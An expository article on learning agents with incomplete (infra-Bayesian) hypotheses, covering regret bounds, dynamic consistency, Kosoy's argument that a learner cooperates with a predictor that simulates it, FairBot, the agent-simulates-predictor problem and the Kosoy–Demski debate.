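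Making Φ₂ more specific doesn't raise the value it guarantees above the −10 that Φ₁ guarantees. Adding the true claim that an agent who pays will get the letter in 90% of rounds raises the guaranteed value of paying only to −19. Agents who pay do lose 19, so a hypothesis on which paying was worth more than −10 would have to be false about something that a paying agent observes.

Φ₁ is true, and the argument works as Kosoy intended, if Φ₁ gives the probability of termites as p over all rounds together and leaves open how termites and letters are related. Kosoy describes the probability as p regardless of whether the letter arrived. This cannot mean that the probability is p in the rounds with a letter, because an agent that refuses has termites in every such round and would soon notice.

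### Hypotheses with probabilities, and how to update them

Φ₁ also contains a probability, which the simple learner described above can't handle. If p = 0.1, termites have a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in three successive rounds, but their appearance wouldn't contradict Φ₁. A learner with such hypotheses needs a statistical test to decide when the evidence against one is strong enough to reject it, and a rule for revising its uncertainty until then.

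Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is a general theory of such hypotheses. A hypothesis can be any closed convex set of distributions. The agent can average over some possibilities using prior weights, as a Bayesian does, and take the worst case over others that it has no basis for weighting.

The obvious way to update a set of distributions, which is to apply Bayes' rule to each member and then take the worst case again, can lead an agent to abandon a good plan halfway through. For example, suppose a light comes on with probability one half, and the agent chooses between A and B only if it does. The payoffs depend on which of two environments the agent is in, and its hypothesis does not specify which.

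| | Light off | Light on, agent picks A | Light on, agent picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First environment** | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| **Second environment** | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Before the light comes on, the plan to pick A is worth 5 in either environment, while the plan to pick B is worth 2 in the first and 7 in the second. A therefore guarantees 5 and B guarantees 2, so the agent plans to pick A. If the agent ignores the other branch once the light comes on, the worst case for A is 0 and the worst case for B is 4, so it picks B. An agent that updates in this way has a guaranteed value of only 2.

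The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by keeping a record of the branch that didn't happen. As Aryal and colleagues explain it, each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it assigns a payoff function f the value

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of μ that is consistent with it and adds the expected payoff from the ruled-out part to b. In the example, both environments keep a weight of one half for the light being on. The first gets an offset of 0 and the second gets 5, which is half its payoff of 10 with the light off. A is now worth ½ × 10 + 0 = 5 in the first environment and ½ × 0 + 5 = 5 in the second, while B is worth 2 and 7. These values are the same as before, so the agent still picks A. A final rescaling makes the values easier to compare with ordinary expectations but doesn't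 change their order.

This property, called dynamic consistency, means that the agent has no reason to depart from a plan merely because it has reached a later stage. Bayesians don't need an offset to get it. When the set contains just one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. Aryal and colleagues checked that their program behaves identically to a Bayesian learner in this case. The offset matters only when different options have different worst cases.

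Their agent's success in Newcomb's problem is weaker evidence about learning than it may seem, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. The authors say it had nothing to learn. The result shows that the choice rule works once the agent has the right description of the predictor.

### How fast such learners can be

Most of the results on learning speed concern bandits, named after slot machines. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses an action in each round, sees an outcome and collects a payoff. For incomplete hypotheses, the regret after T rounds is

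T × V(h) − the expected total payoff,

where h is the true hypothesis. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

Regret here compares the learner's earnings with the 10 that the true hypothesis guarantees, so a learner with low regret must take one box nearly all the time against a predictor that matches each move. Minimising regret leads learners to defect when regret instead compares their earnings with what the other move would have earned with the box's contents held fixed.

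Kosoy proved that regret can grow as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds then roughly doubles the total regret and halves the regret per round. In one of her examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The hypothesis specifies only the average total, not how the trips are divided. The learner gradually finds settings whose worst-case waiting time is as short as if it had known the average from the start.

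Her theorem requires the hypotheses to be linear equations about average outcomes, such as "trips to the beach plus trips to the cinema average θ." Hypotheses that only put a lower limit on the average payoff, such as "the box is full at least half the time," often lead to poor bounds. An agent therefore can't assume that every plausible incomplete hypothesis is quick to learn.

Appel and Kosoy improved the bound and extended the theory to games that last several steps.

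| Result | Setting | Regret, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear hypotheses | Z²(1/s + 1)K√(WT) |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear hypotheses | Z(1/s + 1)K√(WT) |
| Appel and Kosoy | Episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions | H√(S³AT), where T counts episodes |

Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values. K measures how sensitive the equations are to small errors, and s is the sine of the angle at which a hypothesis's set meets the boundary of the space of probability distributions. The first two bounds don't depend on the number of actions or outcomes. If Z is 10, the newer bound is ten times smaller.

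To get these bounds, Appel and Kosoy needed a way to make forecasts when no hypothesis is complete, so they used a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits reliably if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts are far from anything the hypothesis allows. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can then keep profiting forever, so the forecasts must move close to what every true hypothesis allows. One more bettor profits if the forecasts overstate the agent's payoffs, which prevents the agent from relying on good luck that the environment doesn't guarantee. For a finite set of hypotheses, the bound on the total forecasting error grows only with the logarithm of their number, much as it does for a Bayesian.

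They also characterise which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret below T^α for some α < 1. Whether this is possible depends on how much the agent could lose by confusing hypotheses that its observations barely distinguish. The agent can learn if its forecasts improve and this potential loss shrinks fast enough as they do. If the loss shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

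These theorems handle GRIM differently from resettability. In a bandit problem, a hypothesis must hold in every round, whatever happened earlier. GRIM may answer C with either C or D depending on the past, so the only true hypothesis about it is the one that allows everything. The learner is therefore guaranteed only 1 per round. In the multi-step setting, each episode starts afresh, and the hypotheses describe what can happen within an episode.

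None of this limits how much computing time the agent needs. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner can achieve regret of about √T with computing time that grows only polynomially. In that case, the actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the payoff is linear, and the hypotheses are again linear equations. No learner can do better than √T here, apart from logarithmic factors, because the case includes an ordinary bandit problem with that known limit.

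A simpler algorithm in the same paper, with regret of about T^(2/3), closely resembles the learner that tries the best guarantee first. It repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It keeps a set of average outcomes that it treats as possible, which starts small and therefore optimistic, and it chooses the action with the best worst case in that set. When a block's average falls outside the set, the algorithm enlarges the set to include it. Each enlargement takes the place of discarding a refuted hypothesis, and the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the block length.

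Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slight generalisations of their special case are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve them in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An agent with incomplete hypotheses doesn't have to model a predictor in full, but finding the best policy given what it knows can still take more computation than it has.

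## How does a learner come to cooperate with a predictor that simulates it?

The learner finds that the opaque box is full whenever it takes only that box and keeps its reasoning short enough for the predictor to simulate. This guarantees 10 per round, and the learner can do better only if it can get the predictor to fill the box even when it takes both. Kosoy gave this argument in a comment on Finnveden's post, and in the same comment described Newcomb's problem as essentially a Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBot. Her argument is a few paragraphs long and isn't a formal proof.

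### Kosoy's game

Kosoy's agent is a reinforcement learner connected to a computer. Before it moves, it can ask the computer to run any program for a limited time. The agent assumes from the start that the computer's answers are consistent with each other. Its hypotheses about the world can refer to programs. For example, one hypothesis might be that some physical process behaves just as a certain program does.

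This design is meant to save computing time. The learner decides which programs are worth running and when, whereas an ordinary learner works through a fixed list of hypotheses regardless of how much computing time they take. Kosoy called the design Turing reinforcement learning. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the research programme it belongs to, renames such learners "metacognitive agents".

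The agent plays the same predictor again and again. Each round goes as follows.

1. The predictor sees the agent's state at the start of the round, including whatever the agent has learned so far. It also knows the rest of the agent's source code and sees any random bits the agent will use.
2. The predictor simulates the agent's decision.
3. If the agent runs no program that is too expensive for the predictor, the simulation succeeds and the predictor plays the move that the agent will make.
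4. If the agent does run such a program, the prediction may be wrong. In Kosoy's example, the predictor then plays D by default.

Suppose the predictor can simulate a million steps of computation per round, and the agent's decision procedure takes 200,000. The predictor can still finish simulating the agent if the agent also runs a program of 50,000 steps, but not if the program takes 5 million.

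Kosoy also assumes that no program keeps running from one round into the next, which she thinks is only a simplification. Under this assumption, a computationally demanding program can disrupt the simulation only in the round in which the agent runs it, because the predictor starts the next round from the agent's new state.

A learner has to experiment, and a predictor that knows only how often the agent takes one box may leave the box empty in the rounds when the agent tries it. Kosoy's predictor sees the state and the random bits that lead the agent to try one box, so it fills the box in those rounds, and the agent finds $10 there the first time it tries.

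The predictor wouldn't need to see any random bits if the agent were deterministic. A Bayesian with complete hypotheses always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any other, but an agent that prepares for the worst case often prefers to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the agent's policy can beat any fixed choice every time, but can beat a random choice only a third of the time. Randomising helps only if the opponent can't see the random bits. Kosoy suggests that the agent could use only deterministic policies and treat a random number generator as part of the environment, without assuming that its output is hidden from the predictor.

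### The hypothesis that guarantees 10

The agent can learn the incomplete hypothesis that if it runs no computationally intensive programs and plays C, the predictor plays C. This hypothesis doesn't specify what the predictor does if the agent plays D or runs a computationally intensive program. Its guaranteed value is 10, because the agent can choose to meet both conditions.

Kosoy's conclusion follows in three steps.

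1. The hypothesis is true of this predictor. A patient learner that considers it will therefore average at least 10 per round in the limit, if the guarantee for learners with incomplete hypotheses applies.
2. If the predictor never plays C when the agent plays D, no round pays more than 10. The only other possible payoffs are 1 and 0.
3. The learner must therefore average exactly 10 in the limit, and it can do so only if both players cooperate in nearly every round.

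"Nearly every" has a precise meaning here. Let f be the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, with each round weighted by the discount factor. The agent's average payoff is then at most 10f + 1(1 − f). If the learner averages at least 10 − δ, it follows that

1 − f ≤ δ/9.

A learner that averages 9.91, for example, must be cooperating with the predictor in at least 99% of rounds.

The agent doesn't have to find out how much computation the predictor can do. It might consider three versions of the hypothesis, which count a program as long-running if it takes more than a thousand, a million, or a billion steps. The billion-step version may be false, but the agent satisfies the conditions of all three by playing C and running no extra programs, and this earns it 10 whichever version is true.

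*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* counts an agent as having learned a fact when the agent's behaviour is optimal given that fact, so an agent can learn the hypothesis without becoming certain of it. By this definition, an agent that settles on playing C without using compute-heavy programs has learned the hypothesis, even if it has never checked what such a program would do.

Unusually, the hypothesis implies that the agent's thinking can affect the world before the agent acts, since running a program can change what the predictor does. Kosoy therefore gives the agent a prior that allows programs to have side effects. She considers this more realistic, and also necessary to guard against programs that could do harm just by running. But it has a drawback, and she suggests that the best prior may favour hypotheses with few side effects.

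An agent that learns about side effects by trial and error could do itself lasting damage. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* deals with this by assuming that most programs have no irreversible harmful side effects. Kosoy's game fits this assumption, because an agent that runs a program needing a lot of compute loses the contents of the opaque box for at most one round.

### Why knowing the predictor's exact rule guarantees only 1

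Kosoy also considered a variant in which the agent can observe its own state. The agent can then learn a function that gives the predictor's move for every state the agent might be in. This function describes the predictor in far more detail than "C is met by C", but it guarantees the agent a payoff of only 1.

The function leaves open which state the agent will be in. For each state, it fixes one of two responses:

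| Predictor's move for the agent's state | The agent plays C | The agent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 10 | 11 |
| **D** | 0 | 1 |

In the worst case, the agent is always in a state for which the predictor plays D. Playing C then earns 0 and playing D earns 1, so the agent can guarantee itself at most 1. It could guarantee the same amount without knowing anything about the predictor.

The table is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table, and D is better by 1 in both rows. This is the dominance argument for taking both boxes, with the agent's state in place of the box's contents. The argument leaves out the connection between the agent's state and its move. If the agent's state will lead it to play C, the predictor plays C as a result.

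The function can't express this connection because, as Kosoy explained to Finnveden, a reinforcement learner's model of the world contains causes for what the agent observes but none for what it does. Actions are "just set by the agent to whatever it wants". In this respect, she said, reinforcement learning does resemble causal decision theory.

However, the detailed description does no harm. A hypothesis that guarantees 1 does not influence the agent's moves as long as the agent also has the hypothesis "if I run no expensive programs and I play C, the predictor plays C", which guarantees 10. Similarly, the hypothesis that paying prevents termites did not influence the agent's moves in XOR blackmail.

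### What the predictor does when its simulation fails

Kosoy's conclusion depends on her assumption that the agent can't exploit the predictor, and whether it can depends on the predictor's default move. The table gives the agent's payoffs when the predictor always plays its default move against a program that takes a lot of compute.

| The agent | Payoff if the default is D | Payoff if the default is C |
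|---|---|---|
| **runs nothing expensive and plays C** | 10 | 10 |
| **runs nothing expensive and plays D** | 1 | 1 |
| **runs an expensive program and plays C** | 0 | 10 |
| **runs an expensive program and plays D** | 1 | 11 |

If the default is D, the agent can't get more than 10. If the default is C, it can get 11 in every round by running a long program, even a useless one, and then taking both boxes.

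A learner would discover this if it also considered the hypothesis "if I run a compute-heavy program, the predictor plays C", which guarantees it 11 if it defects. It would try this hypothesis before any that guarantees 10. If the predictor defaults to D, the learner gets 1, rejects the hypothesis, and goes on to discover cooperation. If the predictor defaults to C, the learner gets 11 and never has a reason to try anything else. The true hypothesis "if I run no compute-heavy programs and I play C, the predictor plays C" still guarantees at least 10, but the learner now gets more by defecting.

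The default also determines the predictor's long-run accuracy. If the predictor defaults to D, the learner ends up making itself easy to simulate and the predictor is right in nearly every round, whereas a default of C leads the learner to make the predictor wrong in nearly every round.

A default of D can also do harm. An agent that always takes one box but thinks too long first finds the box empty and gets 0. And if a predictor lacks the resources to simulate even the agent's basic decision procedure, it plays D against everyone, so no agent has a reason to cooperate with it.

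The default doesn't have to be D every time. If the predictor plays C with probability q after a failed simulation, an agent that runs a program too demanding to simulate and then defects gets 1 + 10q on average, which exceeds 10 only when q is above 0.9. Kosoy's assumption is therefore slightly stronger than her conclusion requires. The agent may sometimes get 11, as long as no policy averages 10 or more without cooperating.

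FairBot also defaults to D, and Oesterheld calls it "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation". A program that cooperated unless it could prove that its opponent defects would have the same weakness as a predictor that defaults to C. An opponent could get 11 by defecting in a way that takes a very long proof to show.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that all versions of FairBot make a binary distinction, since they either find the proof in the time allowed or don't. For an unfamiliar program, a degree of confidence about what it will do may be more useful. A predictor could use such an estimate when it runs out of time, but this would give the agent a new way to exploit it. If the predictor fills the box whenever cooperation seems more likely than not, an agent gains by looking cooperative in every way the predictor has time to check and then taking both boxes.

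### The learner against four opponents

A small example shows how the learner comes to cooperate. Suppose the learner has only three hypotheses and follows the one with the highest guaranteed value until an observation refutes it.

| Hypothesis | Guaranteed value | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| The other player always plays C | 11 | D |
| C is met by C | 10 | C |
| Anything may happen | 1 | D |

None of them refers to programs, because the learner in this example never runs any. For the same reason, the learner never finds out that "C is met by C" is not quite true of Kosoy's predictor, which may play D against a cooperator that runs a computationally demanding program.

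The next table lists the moves in each round, the learner's first, followed by the learner's payoff.

| Opponent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulating predictor** | (D,D) 1 | (C,C) 10 | (C,C) 10 | (C,C) 10 | (C,C) 10 |
| **Unconditional defector** | (D,D) 1 | (C,D) 0 | (D,D) 1 | (D,D) 1 | (D,D) 1 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | (D,C) 11 | (D,C) 11 | (D,C) 11 | (D,C) 11 | (D,C) 11 |
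| **Tit-for-tat** | (D,C) 11 | (D,D) 1 | (C,D) 0 | (D,C) 11 | (D,D) 1 |

The learner always starts by defecting, because the hypothesis "the other player always plays C" guarantees the highest payoff. The simulating predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, which refutes the hypothesis. In the second round, the learner tries the hypothesis "C is met by C" and cooperates. The predictor foresees this too and fills the box. Nothing refutes this second hypothesis, so both players cooperate from then on.

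The unconditional defector also refutes "the other player always plays C" in the first round and "C is met by C" in the second, after which the learner defects forever. The unconditional cooperator never refutes the learner's first hypothesis, so the learner gets 11 every time.

Tit-for-tat copies the learner's previous move. Against it, the learner ends up with 1 per round, though it could get 10 by cooperating. The learner defects in the second round, so tit-for-tat defects in the third, when the learner tries cooperating. The learner concludes that cooperation doesn't work and gives it up. If it had cooperated once more, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too.

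This is consistent with the learner's guarantee. The hypothesis "C is met by C" is false for tit-for-tat, which plays D against the learner's C if the learner defected in the previous round. The learner's only true hypothesis is "anything may happen", so the theorem guarantees the learner no more than 1.

The learner needs a hypothesis with memory, such as "if I played C in the previous round, the other player plays C now". Under this hypothesis, a learner that keeps cooperating gets at worst 0 in the first round and 10 in every later round. With discount factor γ, that guarantees an average of 10γ, slightly less than "C is met by C", so the learner tries this hypothesis after that one. The first three rounds against tit-for-tat are the same as before. In the fourth round, the learner tests the new hypothesis by playing C, tit-for-tat copies the learner's C from the third round, and the two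 players cooperate from then on.

The table shows the learner's discounted average payoff when γ = 0.99, with and without this fourth hypothesis. The last column shows the payoff it could get if it knew its opponent from the start.

| Opponent | Three hypotheses | Four hypotheses | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulating predictor** | 9.91 | 9.91 | 10 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 |
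| **Unconditional cooperator** | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1.19 | 9.82 | 10 |

Adding the hypothesis raises the learner's payoff against tit-for-tat by more than 8 and lowers it against the unconditional defector by about 0.01, because the learner now cooperates with the defector twice before giving up. Some opponents might start cooperating only after several cooperative moves in a row. To deal with any opponent that needs up to 20, the learner could add a hypothesis for each number from 1 to 20, but it would then play C against the unconditional defector 21 times, losing 1 each time.

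Kosoy's claim about predictors that learn from the agent's past choices relies on hypotheses with memory. She argued that if such a predictor is simple enough, the agent's hypotheses can describe it completely. The agent can therefore learn that one-boxing for long enough will cause the predictor to fill the opaque box.

### What protects the learner from exploitation

FairBot is unexploitable in Barasz and colleagues' sense, so it never gets 0. As Levine states the result, this requires only that PA be right about what the programs in question do, not that every theorem of PA be true.

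The learner has no such protection. It got 0 in the second round against the unconditional defector and in the third round against tit-for-tat. It has to risk this because it can't read its opponent's code, so it must cooperate to find out whether the opponent rewards cooperation.

The irrefutable hypothesis "anything may happen" ensures that the learner averages at least 1 in the long run against any opponent. In this sense the learner can't be exploited, although it may take some losses while it learns. This holds even if the opponent is complex and the learner doesn't understand it. An opponent that reads the learner's state and knows what the learner will try next can only choose when to refute each hypothesis.

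With the three hypotheses above, the learner gets 0 at most once, whatever the opponent does. It cooperates only while following "C is met by C", and it abandons that hypothesis for good the first time the opponent fails to cooperate. When γ = 0.99, it therefore averages at least 0.99, although the general theorem guarantees only 0.01.

A floor of 1 does not guarantee the agent a fair share of what the players could earn together. Consider a stingy predictor that fills the box at most once every five rounds, and only if the agent took one box in the previous four rounds and is about to take one box again. An agent that always takes one box gets 0 four times and then 10, for an average of 2 per round. Defecting earns 1 in any round, so the agent's best policy is to cooperate every time. If the predictor has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma player, it averages 10.8 per round.

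A patient learner with a hypothesis that describes this predictor will accept these terms. The learner does better than if it always defected, so by the long-run standard the predictor does not exploit it. But by the standard that Barasz and colleagues apply to FairBot, the predictor exploits it in four rounds out of five. FairBot would defect in those four rounds and would not get the 10 in the fifth.

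FairBot's protection works in a one-round game, but it requires the opponent's source code and a proof. The learner's protection needs neither, but it takes many rounds, so it is of little use to a learner that cares mainly about the first few.

### What a proof would need

A simplified version of Kosoy's argument follows from the guarantee for the learner in the example. Suppose the learner can run only programs from a short list. Each combination of a program and a move, such as "run the third program and play D", can then count as a single action. The hypothesis "if I run no compute-heavy programs and play C, the predictor plays C" has only one state and is deterministic, so the theorem covers it. If the predictor has enough compute to simulate the learner and defaults to D, a learner with this hypothesis in its finite set averages 10 in the limit.

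The agent that Kosoy described is far more general, and a proof for it would need several further things.

1. **An agent that the predictor can afford to simulate.** Kosoy's condition is about the programs that the agent chooses to run, but the predictor also has to simulate the learning itself. Comparing many hypotheses and working out the best policy for each can take an enormous amount of computation. If this alone exceeds the predictor's budget, the agent can't make itself predictable by running nothing else.

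2. **A theory of learning about programs.** No algorithm can work out everything that is true about what programs do, so the agent can never have a complete and correct account of its own computer. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* hopes to handle this with incomplete hypotheses. In 2023 it listed metacognitive agents as a direction for research and offered starting points, not theorems.

3. **A way to handle chance.** The simple learner's hypotheses contain no probabilities, so a single random error by the predictor could end cooperation for good.

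4. **A world without traps.** Testing a hypothesis by defecting must not ruin the learner's chances later, as it does against GRIM. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the problem is especially acute with other agents, because they have memory. If nothing can erase that memory, the agent can't undo what it has done. If something can, the usual learning theory breaks down in other ways. Kosoy's predictor avoids the problem because it responds only to what the agent is about to do. But the agent's state contains a record of its past, and a predictor that reads the state could decide to punish an old defection forever.

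5. **A useful bound on how long learning takes.** A guarantee in the limit allows the learner to take as long as it likes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates the difficulty with a game in which the agent earns nothing until it enters the right password, a string of n bits, and has to start again after each wrong one. The game is simple to describe, but the time needed to find the password grows exponentially with n. A predictor that began to fill the box only after the agent had made one particular sequence of 20 moves would pose the same problem. There are 1,048,576 such sequences, and the learner might have to try most of them before it found the one that leads to cooperation.

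## What happens if the agent can out-compute the predictor?

An agent with much more computing power than the predictor can work out the prediction before it chooses. Taking both boxes then seems the only sensible move, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets 1, while a much simpler program that always takes one box gets 10. In 2019, Kosoy and Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, debated whether a learner would end up with the smaller payoff. Kosoy thought it depended on whether the predictor responds to the agent's choices. Demski thought an agent could avoid this outcome even in a single round by deciding early.

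### Agent simulates predictor

AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed the problem in April 2010, and Slepnev published it with Drescher's permission in 2011, in *Example decision theory problem*. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has, instead of running the agent's program. The agent can fully simulate the predictor.

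Drescher posed the problem as a challenge to updateless decision theory, which rates each move by what would follow if the agent's program returned it. The theory normally recommends taking one box, because the predictor's forecast depends on what the program returns, but it gives the wrong answer in this problem.

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the box is full.
2. It now regards the contents as settled whatever it does, so taking both boxes is worth 1 more.
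3. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow this reasoning. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box. The agent takes both and gets 1.

Neither side has made a false prediction. The table gives the four rules that an agent could follow once it knows the prediction.

| The agent's rule | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Which prediction would be right | Payoff |
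|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always take one box** | C | C | full | 10 |
| **Always take both** | D | D | empty | 1 |
| **Do what the predictor expects** | C | D | either | 10 or 1 |
| **Do the opposite** | D | C | neither | 11 or 0 |

An agent that waits to learn the prediction and then picks the better move always takes both boxes. To earn 10, it would have to see a full box and still leave the extra 1.

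Drescher credited Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, and others with finding the same difficulty earlier in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A commenter in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* traces it to a bargaining game between a human and an agent that can simulate the human. Each writes a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows about the simulation can benefit from being easier to predict by writing 9, because the agent will foresee the 9 and its best reply is 1.

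### Computing power and trust

Slepnev restated the problem in terms of proofs. In a simplified version of his model, the predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent will take only that box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its moves leads to a payoff of 11, then 10, then 1, then 0, and makes the first move for which it finds a proof.

Suppose the agent uses Peano arithmetic and has plenty of time. The predictor can consider only short proofs, but it uses set theory, which is strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent has time to check the predictor's entire search, so it can prove whether the box is full. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that D leads to 11. If the box is empty, the best it can find is a proof that D leads to 1. Either way, it plays D. The predictor can prove this without much work, so the box stays empty.

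The outcome changes if the two sides swap systems and computing power. The agent no longer has time to check the predictor's search, but it can prove that anything the predictor proves is true. It can therefore prove that the box is full exactly when it plays C. It finds a proof that C leads to 10 and no proof that either move leads to 11, so it plays C. The predictor has time to verify this and fills the box.

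Readers of Slepnev's post questioned whether the harmful version is a reasonable test. One argued that the predictor's stronger axioms give it an unfair advantage, because the agent cannot prove that the predictor is reliable. Taking both boxes may be right if the agent can't trust the predictor, but the agent still gets less than a program that does no reasoning.

Even an agent that wants to be predictable may have trouble proving that it will be. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes D if the agent hasn't finished. A proof about this predictor has to include N. If N is a random number of about a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits, and there are about a million strings of that length. An agent that searches through all possible proofs is therefore likely to run out of steps before it finds the right one. The search can succeed if N is large but has a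 short definition. Kosoy's learner doesn't need such a proof, because it can play C quickly and see whether the box is full.

### Whether the problem is fair

No agent can do well in every problem, since a problem could reward only agents that pick the first option in alphabetical order. Proponents of functional decision theory therefore call a problem fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, but the agent-simulates-predictor problem seems not to be, because two agents that both take one box can get different payoffs if only one of them is simple enough for the predictor to understand.

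In the discussion of *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, some commenters doubted that this excuses an agent for doing badly. One considered a problem fair if it captures something about the real world, and this one may capture something about bargaining. Another suggested a long sequence of these problems, where both sides have enough computing power in each to work out what happened in all the earlier ones. The predictor would be a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them and learns from patterns among them. If the agent settles on a policy, the predictor will eventually learn it, whatever the agent's code looks like.

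This seems to be the best defence of the problem, but it changes the predictor into one that learns from the agent's choices, which makes the problem much easier for a learning agent.

### What the predictor responds to

Demski raised the problem in the discussion of Finnveden's post. He worried that Kosoy's learner would either settle on taking both boxes or never settle. Whichever choice it makes, a hypothesis that predicts a higher payoff for the other choice looks attractive. The learner that tries the best guarantee first doesn't go back and forth, because it permanently discards each hypothesis that an observation refutes.

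Kosoy answered with her distinction between two kinds of predictor. Predictors that learn from the agent's past choices lead the learner to take one box, while those that only analyse its source code lead it to take both.

The first half of this answer needs a qualification, because an agent can exploit some predictors that learn. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the agent took one box in more than half of the last ten rounds. An agent that repeats a pattern of six Cs and four Ds always finds the box full and averages 10.4 per round. A patient learner that understood this predictor would not take one box every time. Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Cs in the last ten rounds. Each D would then gain 1 immediately but lower the expected payoff by 1 in each of the next ten rounds, so a patient agent would cooperate.

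The second half holds because the agent's source code stays the same while it learns. A predictor that looks only at the code, and not at the agent's choices or changing memory, makes the same prediction every round. If the box is always empty, the learner gets 0 whenever it plays C and 1 whenever it plays D. It can't discover through its own play that a different program would have found the box full.

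Kosoy doubted that we should expect an agent to do well here. She had once joked about a "predictor" that was a single line, "return DEFECT", with the comment that it defects only because it knows the agent will defect. An agent that believed the comment and took one box would get 0 forever. Demski agreed that some predictors must be so weak that the agent should ignore them, and he was willing to stop requiring a good theory to handle the purely logical versions of the problem.

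The difference between the two cases matters to a programmer choosing which agent to build. If they replaced the learner with a program that always plays C, they would get 10 from a predictor that reads code and still get 0 from "return DEFECT". But a learner that meets only one predictor and can't change its own code has no evidence of this difference.

Vladimir Nesov, another participant, asked what a predictor should do when the agent can manipulate it. If the predictor starts to scheme in return, he argued, it becomes another agent and is no longer a predictor. Perhaps it can only give up, which works as a commitment not to reward agents it can't predict.

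### Long gaps between meetings

Demski then considered a predictor that does learn from past choices but seldom meets the agent. If the next meeting is far enough away, an agent that discounts the future may prefer the immediate gain from taking both boxes.

The predictor that copies the agent's last move shows when this happens. Taking both boxes gains 1 now and costs 10 at the next meeting. If meetings are m steps apart, a payoff at the next meeting has a weight of γᵐ, so taking one box is better when

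10γᵐ > 1, or γᵐ > 0.1.

With γ = 0.99 per step, this holds if meetings are at most 229 steps apart.

| γ per step | Longest gap at which one box is better |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 229 steps |
| 0.999 | 2,301 steps |
| 0.9999 | 23,024 steps |

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the box is full at the first meeting. If meetings are 100 steps apart, always taking one box yields a discounted total of 15.8, and always taking both yields 11.6. If meetings are 300 steps apart, always taking one box yields 10.5, and always taking both yields 11.1.

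Kosoy responded that an agent in the 300-step case should take both boxes, because it values the present much more than the next meeting and no policy that sometimes takes one box would give it a higher total. She added that the agent would make a binding commitment to take one box next time if the predictor could see it. The agent could then take both boxes now and still find the opaque one full at the next meeting. If it kept renewing the commitment, it would get 11 once and 10 at every later meeting, for a discounted total of 11.5.

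Demski thought this made the agent's discounting look wrong in the same way as hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter makes patient plans for the future but abandons them when the time comes. The comparison doesn't fit the copying predictor, because an agent with a constant γ faces the same trade-off at every meeting and has no reason to change its plan. It fits better when the predictor can see a commitment, because the agent then wants the predictor to expect one move but would rather make the other.

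Kosoy's claims are about the limit as γ approaches 1. For any fixed gap between meetings, the agent takes one box once γ is close enough to 1. But if the gap grew with γ, from 300 steps at γ = 0.99 to 3,000 at γ = 0.999 and so on, the weight on the next meeting would stay near 0.05 and the agent would always prefer both boxes.

### Deciding early

Demski's stronger argument applies even to an agent that cares only about the first round. Suppose the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and some time to think before they first meet. The predictor is much slower than the agent, but it is a logical inductor, so it can learn from similar problems without playing any rounds. If it predicts the first round correctly, an agent that takes one box gets 10 in that round and an agent that takes both gets 1, so the agent would rather be one that takes one box. Demski wanted a definition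 of regret that counts the loss from taking both boxes, so that a learner with low regret would take one.

Kosoy doubted that an agent much more powerful than the predictor could still be predictable in the first round, since it could simulate the predictor and do the opposite of the prediction. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no particular reason to. The payoffs support Demski's reply, because an agent that always does the opposite takes only the opaque box when it is empty, earning 0 instead of 1.

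Her other objection is harder to answer. The agent has to learn somehow that the predictor is right in the first round. For example, it might meet many predictors in turn and find that each was right the first time. But it would then have learned that taking one box gets the box filled, so it would take one box without any new definition of regret.

Demski proposed treating a decision as something that happens over time. A slower predictor can't predict an agent that spends all its time calculating and decides at the end. But the agent could decide early and go on refining its other beliefs. If the predictor can follow only the first 1,000 steps of a million-step deliberation, an agent that settles on one box within those steps can get 10. Nesov had earlier made a similar suggestion, that the agent decide quickly and not simulate the predictor.

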